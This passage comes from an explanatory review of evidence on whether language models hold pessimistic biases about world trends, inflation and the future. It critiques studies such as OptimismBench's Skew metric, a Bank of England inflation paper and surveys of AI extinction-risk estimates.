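For example, if the original BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 20% and a copy gave it 30%, the score would be 1.5. Chu and colleagues also counted synonyms such as "required".

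The scores had a correlation of 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience that chose the answer, compared with 0.274 for the original BERT, which had been given no news. So the news seems to have moved the copies toward the views of the people who follow it. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap slightly, and the correlation fell to 0.190 when Chu and colleagues left out the synonyms. BERT also predates COVID-19, so a week of health-agency bulletins might have raised the correlation too.

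News didn't always make the copies gloomier. When asked to complete a sentence about how big a threat the virus was to Americans' health, the copy trained on Fox News favoured "minor" more than the copy trained on CNN did. One of the most similar sentences in the Fox News training text said that most people get only mild or moderate symptoms, which was accurate and reassuring.

In a second study, Chu and colleagues trained copies on a month of economic news and compared them with 24 months of American consumer confidence surveys. The overall correlation was only 0.104, but it varied a lot with the kind of question:

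| Question about | Correlation with survey answers |
| --- | --- |
| How the country has been doing | 0.376 |
| How the country will do | 0.264 |
| How the respondent will do | 0.129 |
| How the respondent has been doing | −0.265 |

This makes sense if people learn about their own finances from experience and about the national economy largely from the media. Questions about global poverty are most like the first row, because few people in rich countries can check the answer against their own lives.

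Chu and colleagues stress that they didn't measure whether the news caused the public's opinions. Their work on BERT was an experiment, though, because a copy and the original differed only in the added training, and it shows that news can change a model's answers. But a copy was trained 20 times on one outlet's articles about one subject. News is far less concentrated in a commercial model's training, where it probably makes up less than a tenth of the web text. The survey questions were also about opinions, and a model can learn an audience's opinions without getting any statistic wrong.

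A newer study, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), makes it more plausible that a model could learn a gloomy belief from text that never states it. The study trained models on people's reactions to situations, then tested whether the models had adopted the underlying belief. In six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), choices moved 14 to 23 points toward that belief on test items that the training didn't cover. Removing the items most similar to the training material changed the shift by at most about two points, so the models weren't just repeating familiar replies.

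News could work in the same way. A famine report doesn't mention the global poverty rate, but a reporter's despair might still teach a model that the world is getting worse. But the study didn't use news, and it trained each copy of a model on a single belief. In ordinary pretraining, a model would also see the statistics and many reactions that express the opposite belief.

Ordinary pretraining provides some indirect evidence. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models distinguish possible events from impossible ones better than they distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The paper suggests reporting bias as a cause, because it makes unlikely events look common in text, while impossible ones hardly appear. That explanation is plausible but untested, and it concerns everyday events. A model could misjudge how likely those are and still be right about global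 trends such as the poverty rate.

### Reading news in a prompt

In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), Bybee sampled 300 Wall Street Journal articles from every month between 1984 and 2021. Bybee gave the headlines one at a time to GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and asked whether the news would increase or decrease the S&P 500 (an index of large American companies' share prices) and 13 other economic measures. The model could also answer "uncertain".

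| Measure | Increase | Decrease | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | 15.1% | 26.8% | 58.0% |
| Real GDP | 20.5% | 20.9% | 58.6% |
| Real consumption | 11.5% | 17.7% | 70.8% |
| Residential investment | 8.7% | 16.5% | 74.9% |
| Interest rate on top-rated bonds | 11.1% | 14.9% | 74.0% |
| Consumer prices | 7.9% | 6.5% | 85.7% |

Of the answers that gave a direction for the S&P 500, 64% were "decrease", although the index rose more than twentyfold over the period. This lean could come from pessimism the model inherited or from the news text it was given, since Bybee describes each answer as the product of both the model and the text.

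The first row of the table would be the same whether the negative lean came from the headlines or from the model. If a neutral economist read the same headlines and judged that 27% were bad for share prices and 15% were good, the model's lean would accurately reflect the news. If the economist judged that 21% were bad and 21% were good, the lean would come from the model.

The model's weights stayed the same, so changes in its answers from month to month must come mainly from the news. Those changes tracked surveys of investors and finance chiefs fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.47. The correlation persisted for articles published after the model's training cut-off, which suggests that the answers didn't simply reflect training data about later events. However, these results can't show whether the constant bias in the answers comes from the model or the newspaper, because either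 source would produce the same pattern.

The model's answers may be correct, because Bybee asked about the effect of each headline, not whether the index would be higher in a year. An index can rise for decades while most of the stories that affect it are bad, if steady growth rarely makes headlines or a few good stories outweigh many bad ones. Part of the apparent pessimism could also be a preference for the word "decrease", which the model chose more often than "increase" for 12 of the 14 measures, including bond rates, where a fall isn't clearly bad news.

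To find where the lean comes from, a researcher could have economists label a sample of the headlines. The researcher could also give the model pairs of opposite headlines, such as "Profits rise 5%" and "Profits fall 5%", and check whether it reacts more often to the bad one.

### One example against a long trend

News in a prompt might also mislead a model through availability bias, which in people is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 cognitive biases, including this one, in management decisions. The availability test compares a model's probability estimate for an outcome with and without a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

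A change in the estimate can be justified. One recent factory accident is weak evidence that accidents are common at that factory, so a careful reader might raise the estimate a little. But a single famine should hardly affect an estimate of the global poverty rate, which rests on surveys of millions of people. A good test of availability bias about global trends would add a famine report to the prompt, ask for the poverty rate, and count any large increase in the estimate as an error.

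Forecasting studies come closer to testing how models weigh news against statistics. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles helped models in some ways, such as by clarifying a question's time frame. But the models tended to give recent news too much weight compared with the historical trends they had learned in pretraining. Rumours also led them to change correct answers to wrong ones. In one case, a model got a question about an academic programme called MATS wrong because most of the retrieved articles were about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

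Giving a model more articles doesn't necessarily help. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave three small DeepSeek models either the latest news item on a question or the whole sequence of items. The models had to predict whether a forecast would go up, go down or stay the same. All three had trouble recognising when it would stay the same, and two did worse with the full sequence because they expected more movement. This could matter for slow trends, since news about poverty is full of events even in years when the rate barely changes. But the models also confused "up" with "down", so the errors don't look specifically pessimistic.

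How a system picks articles may add to the problem. *The Corroboration Illusion: When More News Makes LLM Forecasts Less True* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to rate each article's relevance to a forecasting question from 1 to 6. Ten reports on the same famine could all score 6, and the scores wouldn't show that the reports describe one event.

Reading can also shift a model's opinions more generally. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), AI assistants' stated beliefs moved toward the political direction of the material they read. Hiding the sentences most relevant to the topic had no consistent effect on the shift, so it doesn't seem to depend on a few persuasive lines. The assistants' behaviour changed less than their stated beliefs. As with the consumer surveys, people disagree about the beliefs tested, so the result is weak evidence about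 whether reading would change a figure the model can recall.

### Inflation: a model, households and official figures

Inflation is one of the few subjects on which researchers have compared a model with both the public and official statistics. People dislike inflation, so overestimating it counts as a pessimistic error. In the Bank of England working paper *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) had a version of GPT-3.5 answer the Bank's survey of British households. They chose this version because its training cut-off was September 2021, before the surge in prices that peaked in late 2022.

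For each of the 4,472 people in the February 2023 survey, the model received a short description of the person's age, income, housing and so on, with an instruction to pretend to be that person. The prompt then listed recent inflation rates: 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. Next came a question about how prices had changed over the last 12 months, with a list of ranges in shuffled order as possible answers. The prompt didn't mention the date.

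The table compares the answers at a temperature of zero, where they vary least by chance. The last three rows show differences between groups, in percentage points.

| | Households | Model | Official figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Inflation a year later | 5.1% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| People aged 55–64, compared with 16–24 | +5.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
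| Mortgage holders, compared with council tenants | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| South East England, compared with Scotland | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

The model's estimates of overall inflation were too pessimistic and further from the truth than the public's, both for the past year and for the year ahead. But its estimates of some differences between groups were much closer to the official figures than the public's were. Older people in the survey reported far higher inflation than young people did, although their actual inflation was slightly lower. The model avoided that error when it answered as the same people, so it wasn't just copying the public's misperceptions. It did worse on regions, predicting differences that hardly existed.

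At a high temperature the model's average fell to 9.4%, which was closer to the official rate than the households' 8.6%. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Anesti and colleagues had picked the temperature to match households' answers in an earlier survey, and the average fell partly because some simulated people now answered that prices had gone down. Those answers were badly wrong but offset others that were too high.

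### Too much weight on food

The model reacted far too strongly to food prices. Food and restaurants make up 17% of the official price index, so a one-point rise in their inflation rate should add 0.17 points to overall inflation. Over the range where the model responded steadily, it raised its estimate by 0.68 points, four times as much as it should have. It was nearly as oversensitive to energy prices. Its response to other prices was about right once their inflation rate passed 2%, but below that it hardly reacted.

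Because the effect of one price can depend on the others, Anesti and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. To find energy's contribution, they measured how much the model's estimate rose when they changed energy inflation from zero to 88%, with the other rates either at zero or at their actual levels. They then averaged the four results:

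energy's contribution = 1/3 × rise with the others at zero + 1/6 × rise with only food added + 1/6 × rise with only other prices added + 1/3 × rise with both added

By this measure, food and restaurants contributed 6.2 points to the model's estimate, energy 2.8 and everything else 1.8. Multiplying each category's inflation rate by its weight in the index gives about 2.4 points for food and restaurants, 3.6 for energy and 3.9 for everything else.

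People also overreact to food prices. In Anesti and colleagues' analysis of past surveys, a one-point rise in food and restaurant inflation went with a rise of about 0.3 points in households' estimates of inflation, nearly twice what the price index implies. Economists usually explain this by how often people buy groceries. A model doesn't buy groceries, so if its estimates show the same pattern, it could have learned it from text, including news about food prices.

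But the experiment allows for other explanations. The prompt told the model to pretend to be an ordinary person, so it may have exaggerated food prices to imitate one. The prompt also listed food first and gave everything else a single figure at the end, without mentioning that this last group made up 79% of the index. If the model lacked the weights, it might easily have relied too much on the first numbers. Listing the prices in a different order, stating the weights and removing the instruction to pretend would help separate these explanations.

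### Why newer models gave higher answers

When Anesti and colleagues left out the price figures, the original model's answer was about 3%, close to the long-run average of 2.6%. They then put the same question to OpenAI's later models, and the average answer rose by about three percentage points with each later year of release. Of the study's results, this looks most like an effect of news, since the cost of living was constantly in British headlines after 2021.

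However, the later models may have learned about the surge from their training data. The prompt used the phrase "current inflation" without a date, and a model trained on text from early 2023 could reasonably answer 9%. By the following February, the official rate was down to 3.8%, so the same answer would look very pessimistic. The answer would reflect outdated information, which the model could have learned from the statistics office as easily as from newspapers.

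News in pretraining is an even less convincing explanation for some models. The upward trend also appeared among models with the same stated cut-off of September 2021, whose pretraining data shouldn't have included any articles about the surge. Anesti and colleagues suspect that these models learned later information when OpenAI trained them further on human feedback, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data. The stated cut-off could also be inaccurate.

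Newer models might also be better at playing a role. Households put inflation at 8.6% in February 2023, so a model that imitates them more faithfully would give a higher answer than one that falls back on the historical average. The model could do this without having any false belief about inflation.

Knowledge of the surge seems the most likely cause, though the study can't rule out the others. Asking each model about inflation in 2015 would be a useful check. A model that had become more pessimistic about prices in general should overestimate the 2015 figure too, while one that had only learned about the surge should get it right. The question should give the date and leave out the invented person.

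Models trained only on text from before a fixed date could provide a cleaner comparison. Anesti and colleagues tried one with a cut-off of December 2021, but it was small and often chose several options at once or made up its own. Even with better models, comparing a 2021 version with a 2023 version would not separate the effect of news stories from that of official statistics, because both reported higher inflation during those two years.

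### Retelling the news

A model can also affect how gloomy people are by changing the news it passes on. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, then summarise that second summary, as in the telephone game. They ran five of these chains for each experiment.

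One story, about a woman flying to Australia, included good events, such as an upgrade to business class, and bad ones, such as sitting beside a man with a nasty cold. The share of bad details that survived in the summaries was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of good ones. The story also had ambiguous details, which mostly became negative in the summaries. For example, a man who took an old woman's bag became a thief. In another experiment, which used a report on running shoes, warnings about injuries survived much better than other information. People show the same tendencies in this kind of experiment.

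Most of the loss happened in the first summary, so a single request to shorten an article could bias it. But Acerbi and Stubbersfield used only one model and one prompt, and they compared good and bad events in only one story. Keeping a warning about injuries also makes sense in a summary for someone who wants to buy the shoes.

Results from other retelling experiments are less gloomy. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* had 1,068 people rate retellings and found that the emotion in ChatGPT's versions stayed stable. The paper suggests that both results could be right, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, and a model could keep the negative ones while adding new material that balances the mood.

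Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, with 50 steps, six models and 20 starting texts. They used software to score how positive each text was, from −1 to 1. When they asked the models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, the spread of scores stayed much the same. To see where each kind of chain was heading, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

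final score = a + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the score toward a/(1 − s), wherever the text started. With invented values of a = 0.3 and s = 0.4, for example, every text would drift toward 0.5, which is fairly cheerful. A text starting at −0.8, which is very negative, would reach about zero after one chain and 0.3 after a second. Perez and colleagues found that texts drifted toward more positive scores when models could continue a text or take inspiration from it than when they had to rephrase it. Greater freedom therefore made at least the models' wording more cheerful.

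The most relevant evidence on news comes from Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from CNN and National Public Radio, as well as 1,000 product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Across both kinds of text, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. That figure by itself doesn't show whether the summaries became gloomier, but Alessa and colleagues also list every type of change. Adding these up for the interviews gives:

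| Model | Summary more positive than the interview | Summary more negative than the interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 16.4% | 9.8% |

All four models made the interviews more positive more often than they made them more negative. Most of the positive shifts were from negative to neutral. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models seem to tone down strong feelings, whether positive or negative. Some of the changes may be noise in the labels, since a borderline text can get a different label after light editing. If more interviews started out negative than neutral, that alone could explain why more of them became more positive.

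These summaries contradict the telephone game less than they seem to. A model could keep an article's bad events but describe them in calmer words, which would improve the label even though the reader still learned mostly about bad events. Neither study tested whether readers' estimates of anything got worse.

### News against statistics

The third claim is that news shapes a model's answers about an indicator more than statistics do. Chu and colleagues showed that concentrated training on news changes a model's answers, but they didn't add any statistics that pointed the other way. The forecasting studies found that recent news in a prompt can override a long trend. That is closer to the claim, but it concerns how a model uses articles in its prompt, not what it learned from articles in training. In the inflation study, adding official figures to the prompt raised the model's average answer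 from 3.2% to 10.8%, but the model gave some of those figures the wrong weight.

None of these experiments tested beliefs about global poverty or mortality. They also did not test beliefs about obscure indicators or the direction of recent trends, where the claim is more plausible.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) has a design that researchers could adapt to study news. It continues pretraining an existing model on text about a set of facts, and varies the share of that text that supports a false version, for example 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. It then measures whether the model prefers the true or the false version. News about poverty is mostly true, so an experiment on news would need to vary something else, such as the mix of disaster reports and statistical reports about the same countries.

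Researchers could train one copy of the model only on disaster reports, another only on statistical reports, and others on mixtures of the two, keeping the total amount of text the same. They should train another copy on unrelated text, because any extra training can make a model forget things. None of the disaster reports should mention a global rate. If the copies trained on more disaster reports gave higher estimates of poverty and child mortality, and lower estimates of vaccination, the news would be the cause. The mixtures would also show how many statistical reports it takes to cancel the effect.

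## Are models pessimistic about the future?

Pessimism about the future is harder to detect than an error about the poverty rate, because nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) try to get around this by asking a model, in separate prompts, for the probability that each situation they describe will turn out well and the probability that it will turn out badly. The two answers should add up to 100%.

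In one of Cho and Koshiyama's 60 scenarios, a university student has attended most classes before an exam and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. They ask models in one prompt how likely the student is to pass, and in another how likely the student is not to pass. Other scenarios involve exercise routines, online shops, second-hand furniture and local policies such as congestion pricing. They wrote the scenarios so that reasonable estimates could fall between 20% and 80%. None of the scenarios is about poverty, child mortality or any other global trend.

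Cho and Koshiyama gave the scenarios to 16 models from eight companies and turned each pair of answers into a score they call Skew. They label 14 of the models optimistic, with average scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. They label the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic. All 16 averages are too far from zero to be due to chance. But Skew doesn't measure optimism, so these results don't show that most models have the opposite of the bias people suspect them of learning from the news.

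### What Skew measures

Cho and Koshiyama define the score, in percentage points, as:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

This compares the model's estimate of success with the estimate implied by its answer about failure. Removing the brackets gives:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The score depends only on the sum of the two answers, so swapping them doesn't change it. A model that gives success 80% and failure 40% scores +20, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 80%. Both count as equally optimistic, although only the first gives success the higher probability.

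In the paper's opening example, a model rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. These answers score −15, which is pessimistic by the paper's rule, though most people would call them hopeful. In the exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. Cho and Koshiyama also describe this pair, which scores −8, as pessimistic.

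So Skew shows whether a model's answers add up to more or less than 100. A model can score high by overstating the chance of whatever the question asks about. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found this bias in three older models, using 568 yes/no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, GPT-4o overstated the chance of "yes" by 11.8 percentage points, Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.0 and a version of Claude Sonnet by 7.1. A model that overstated the chances of success and failure by 7 points each would have a Skew of +14, higher than all but one of the 16 models, without favouring either outcome.

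Models also break the rules of probability in other ways, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the pattern resembles the one in people. The answers may fail to add up partly because the questions about an event and its opposite are asked separately. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), Google's Gemma estimated the chances of dice rolls. When a single prompt asked about both an event and its opposite, and let the model reason first, the two answers almost always added up to 100%.

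Skew is still worth knowing because a model whose answers add up to 117% must be wrong somewhere, although we can't tell from skew whether the model is too hopeful or too gloomy. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models for a related kind of inconsistency and found that a model's persistently inconsistent answers also tended to be further from the truth.

### Comparing models on the same scenarios

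For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama also publish the average answers about success and failure separately, which allows a better comparison. The answer about failure implies a second estimate of success, so we can average the two:

balanced estimate = (P(success) + 100 − P(failure)) / 2

If a model overstates whatever the question asks about, the two errors cancel. The last column below applies this formula to the published averages.

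| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Balanced estimate of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |

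Sonnet is only 3.5 points more pessimistic than GPT-5.4-mini about the same scenarios, although their Skews are almost 21 points apart. Haiku and Gemini Pro, which Cho and Koshiyama label optimistic, are slightly more pessimistic than Sonnet, though a gap of a point or less could easily be noise. The six models seem to agree about the future much more closely than their Skews suggest.

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities while judging risks almost accurately. That conclusion assumes that 50% of the scenarios would turn out well, but nobody knows how many of these imaginary students would pass or how many of the shops would make money. If the true figure is 43%, Sonnet's estimate of success is right and its estimate of failure is about 8 points too low. All six models are too pessimistic if the figure is 60%, and too optimistic if it is 40%.

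The inconsistency disappears when a scenario contains the answer. On 15 control questions, such as one stating that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants, the models repeated or calculated the right figure, and their Skew was zero. This fits the idea that a general tilt affects answers only when a model has no number to rely on. The support is weak, though, because repeating a number from the prompt is much easier than recalling one from training.

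Adding one sentence to a scenario can change the estimates more than switching models does. Cho and Koshiyama added either an encouraging line (a startup has kept several customers through multiple contracts) or a discouraging one (its expenses are rising almost as fast as its revenue). In GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, the encouraging lines raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and the discouraging lines lowered them by 7 to 10. Both kinds of line are relevant evidence, so some change is reasonable. If the models gave more weight to bad news than to good, the discouraging lines should have had the larger effect, but the encouraging lines may just have been stronger evidence.

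Forecasts of real events can eventually turn out wrong, and one set of them is closer to the subject of the news. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) had models predict whether conflicts would escalate. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, countries that the paper classes as over-covered. It missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. If heavy coverage of conflict made a model expect more of it, GPT-4o should have raised too many alarms in exactly these countries. (Saying "no" every time was right in 115 cases out of 120, so the model may just have been following the odds.)

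A Llama model did the opposite in countries with little news coverage. It predicted escalation every time and was right in about a quarter of cases. The error is pessimistic, but it occurred where the model had the least news to learn from.

### Does pretraining give every model the same tilt?

If models pick up pessimism from the news during pretraining, base models should already have it. Cho and Koshiyama gave their scenarios to eleven base models and to the developer's chat version of each. The two versions share an architecture and pretraining data, so any difference between them should come from post-training.

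| Model | Skew of base model | Skew of chat model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
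| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Six of the base models score above zero and five below. Post-training changed the scores a lot, lowering them for every Qwen model and raising them for every Llama model. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Alibaba rewarded Qwen more for truthfulness and Meta rewarded Llama more for helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

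This seems to be evidence against the idea that pretraining text tilts every model the same way. Even the four Qwen3 base models, which presumably trained on similar text, range from −12.4 to +16.1. But these scores are still sums. Base models haven't learned to answer questions reliably, and a small one may write much the same number whatever the prompt. A model that wrote "33" every time would score −34, close to Llama-3.2-1B's score. Some base models also had trouble with the answer format. The two larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral model only 11%.

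All eleven base models may therefore share a lean toward pessimism, considering failure more likely than success, and their Skews may differ for unrelated reasons. The published comparison doesn't separate the answers about success from those about failure. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so calculating the balanced estimate for each base model should be fairly easy and would test the idea much better.

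Other comparisons of base and chat models disagree about where a bias comes from. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that three base models were near the American political centre, while their chat versions answered as consistently as strong partisans. It concludes that post-training produces the partisanship. However, the base models gave a near-even mix of conservative and liberal answers, as would a model that answered more or less at random.

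*SoundnessBench* (2026) found almost no difference between the base and chat versions of a Qwen3.5 model when they judged research proposals that experts had already assessed. The base model recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and 92.5% of the strong ones, and the chat model recognised 19.2% and 92.8%. Both overrated most of the weak proposals. Unlike Skew, this test compares the models' answers with expert judgments, so it can identify optimism, at least about research ideas. That optimism seems to predate post-training.

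Spiro's results are weaker evidence of a shared tilt than they first appear. The errors of the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro suggests overlapping training data as one possible reason. But part of that correlation must come from the outcomes the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is either 0 or 1. If one forecaster answered 40% to every question and another answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, although neither had learned anything.

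Post-training also affects a model's tone, which is separate from its estimates. Early evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which had models write about different races and religions. Models trained on human ratings wrote much more positive text than plain language models did.

### Warnings and recommendations

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They conclude that the bias must have a deeper cause than the prompt's wording, because the warning removed only about a third of the model's Skew of +10.

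The figures don't support that conclusion. Skew adds two estimates, so if the answers about success and failure each fell by 3.5 points, Skew would fall by 7, which is most of the observed drop. A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure. If it changed both by 10 points, it would become much more pessimistic, but its Skew would stay the same. We would need the two averages separately to tell whether the warning worked.

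Prompts can have much larger effects. When *SoundnessBench* used what it calls aggressive prompting, the chat model went from recognising 19.2% of the weak proposals to 89.3%, but it then recognised only 17.2% of the strong ones. The base model shifted even further, to 98.7% of the weak proposals and 3.4% of the strong ones. Both models went from overrating proposals to underrating them, without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

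A smaller experiment by Cho and Koshiyama suggests that a model's outlook depends on the task. For ten of the scenarios, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend taking an action and how strongly they would recommend the alternative, each from 0 to 100. Six of the seven had a negative Skew, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B. The same models then rated how significant the opportunities and risks were in each scenario, and all seven scores were positive, from about +16 to +42. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution when recommending and optimism when weighing risks.

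There is a simpler explanation, which is that these ratings have no reason to add up to 100. For example, one pair asks whether a council should approve a bike lane proposal in its current form or set it aside for further study. A model can be lukewarm about both. Llama's score means that its two ratings added up to about 30 on average, so it recommended neither course strongly. Similarly, a project can have large opportunities and large risks at once, and a model that rated both at 70 would score +40. (It is also unclear exactly what the models did in the second task, because an appendix describes them as listing three factors and labelling each one positive or negative.)

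The experiment shows that models tend to give higher ratings for significance than for recommendations. To show that models are cautious, Cho and Koshiyama would have to compare the ratings for acting and not acting. A model that rated acting 10 and not acting 20 would be cautious, and one with those ratings reversed would not, but both would score −70.

### The risk of human extinction from AI

For some questions about the future, there will never be enough data to say who was too pessimistic. One is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers that 241 models from 33 developers gave to this question in November 2026. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between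 3.5% and 15.8%.

The wording comes from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because some gave very high figures. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' answers are therefore more pessimistic than the researchers' median but less pessimistic than their mean. They also vary far less than the researchers' answers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread a little, but far too little to explain the difference.

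Surveys of other groups used different questions, so comparisons with them are rough. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a slightly altered version of the researchers' question to people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject.

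| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 241 language models | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 10.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| American adults, 2023 | Extinction by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | |
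| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The American public's median estimate is higher than the models', even though the public was asked about a narrower outcome with a deadline. But the most common answer in that survey was only about 1%, so respondents disagreed a lot. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct.

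Experts are sometimes gloomier than the public about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median member of the public gave it 35%.

None of these figures can serve as the correct answer in a test of whether models are pessimistic. Researchers who study AI know more about it than most people, but no one has a track record of predicting human extinction, and the experts' answers change fivefold depending on how fast they assume AI will progress. The outcome wouldn't settle much either, because an estimate of 10% could be reasonable even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

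The models' close agreement probably comes from their training. Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. In their explanations, 18% mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or forecasters, and published estimates of 5% or 10% are easy to find. If the models learned their number from those estimates, alarming news stories needn't have influenced it.

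Two of Kauk's findings fit less well with the idea that models simply copy published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the fitted figure rising from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those that cost $16. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimate hardly changed, but the upper end of the range they considered plausible rose. More capable models may understand the risk better, or they may have learned more from writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still arrive at about 10%.

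## How can a directional error be corrected?

A model's forecasts can be too pessimistic and still pass the usual check, which is calibration. A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that, for example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of 100 good outcomes, such as a country meeting its vaccination target, and 80 of them happen. It also gives a 70% chance to each of 100 bad outcomes, such as a new famine, and 60 of them happen. Altogether, 140 of the 200 events happen, or 70%, so the model appears well calibrated even though its forecasts were 10 percentage points too low for good outcomes and 10 points too high for bad ones.

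Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, show the same cancellation in simulated data. They created three groups of cases, with forecasts too high in one, too low in another and accurate in the third. The calibration curve for all the cases together, which plots the forecasts against how often the events happened, looked nearly perfect. They also examined twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that such hidden errors were common, though some models had much the same bias on every kind of question.

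Their method searches for groups that nobody has identified in advance. For pessimism, the groups are already known, so a tester can draw one curve for good outcomes and another for bad ones. In the example, the curves show that 70% should become 80% for good outcomes and 60% for bad ones. A correction based only on the 70% figure has to treat both alike and would leave them unchanged.

Separate curves also help when a model overstates the chance of any outcome it is asked about, as Spiro found in three older models. Suppose the model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time for good outcomes and 50% of the time for bad ones. The combined curve shows 60%, so a tester might lower every 70% forecast to 60%. That would remove the general overstatement, but the forecasts would still be too pessimistic, at 10 points too low for good outcomes and 10 points too high for bad ones.

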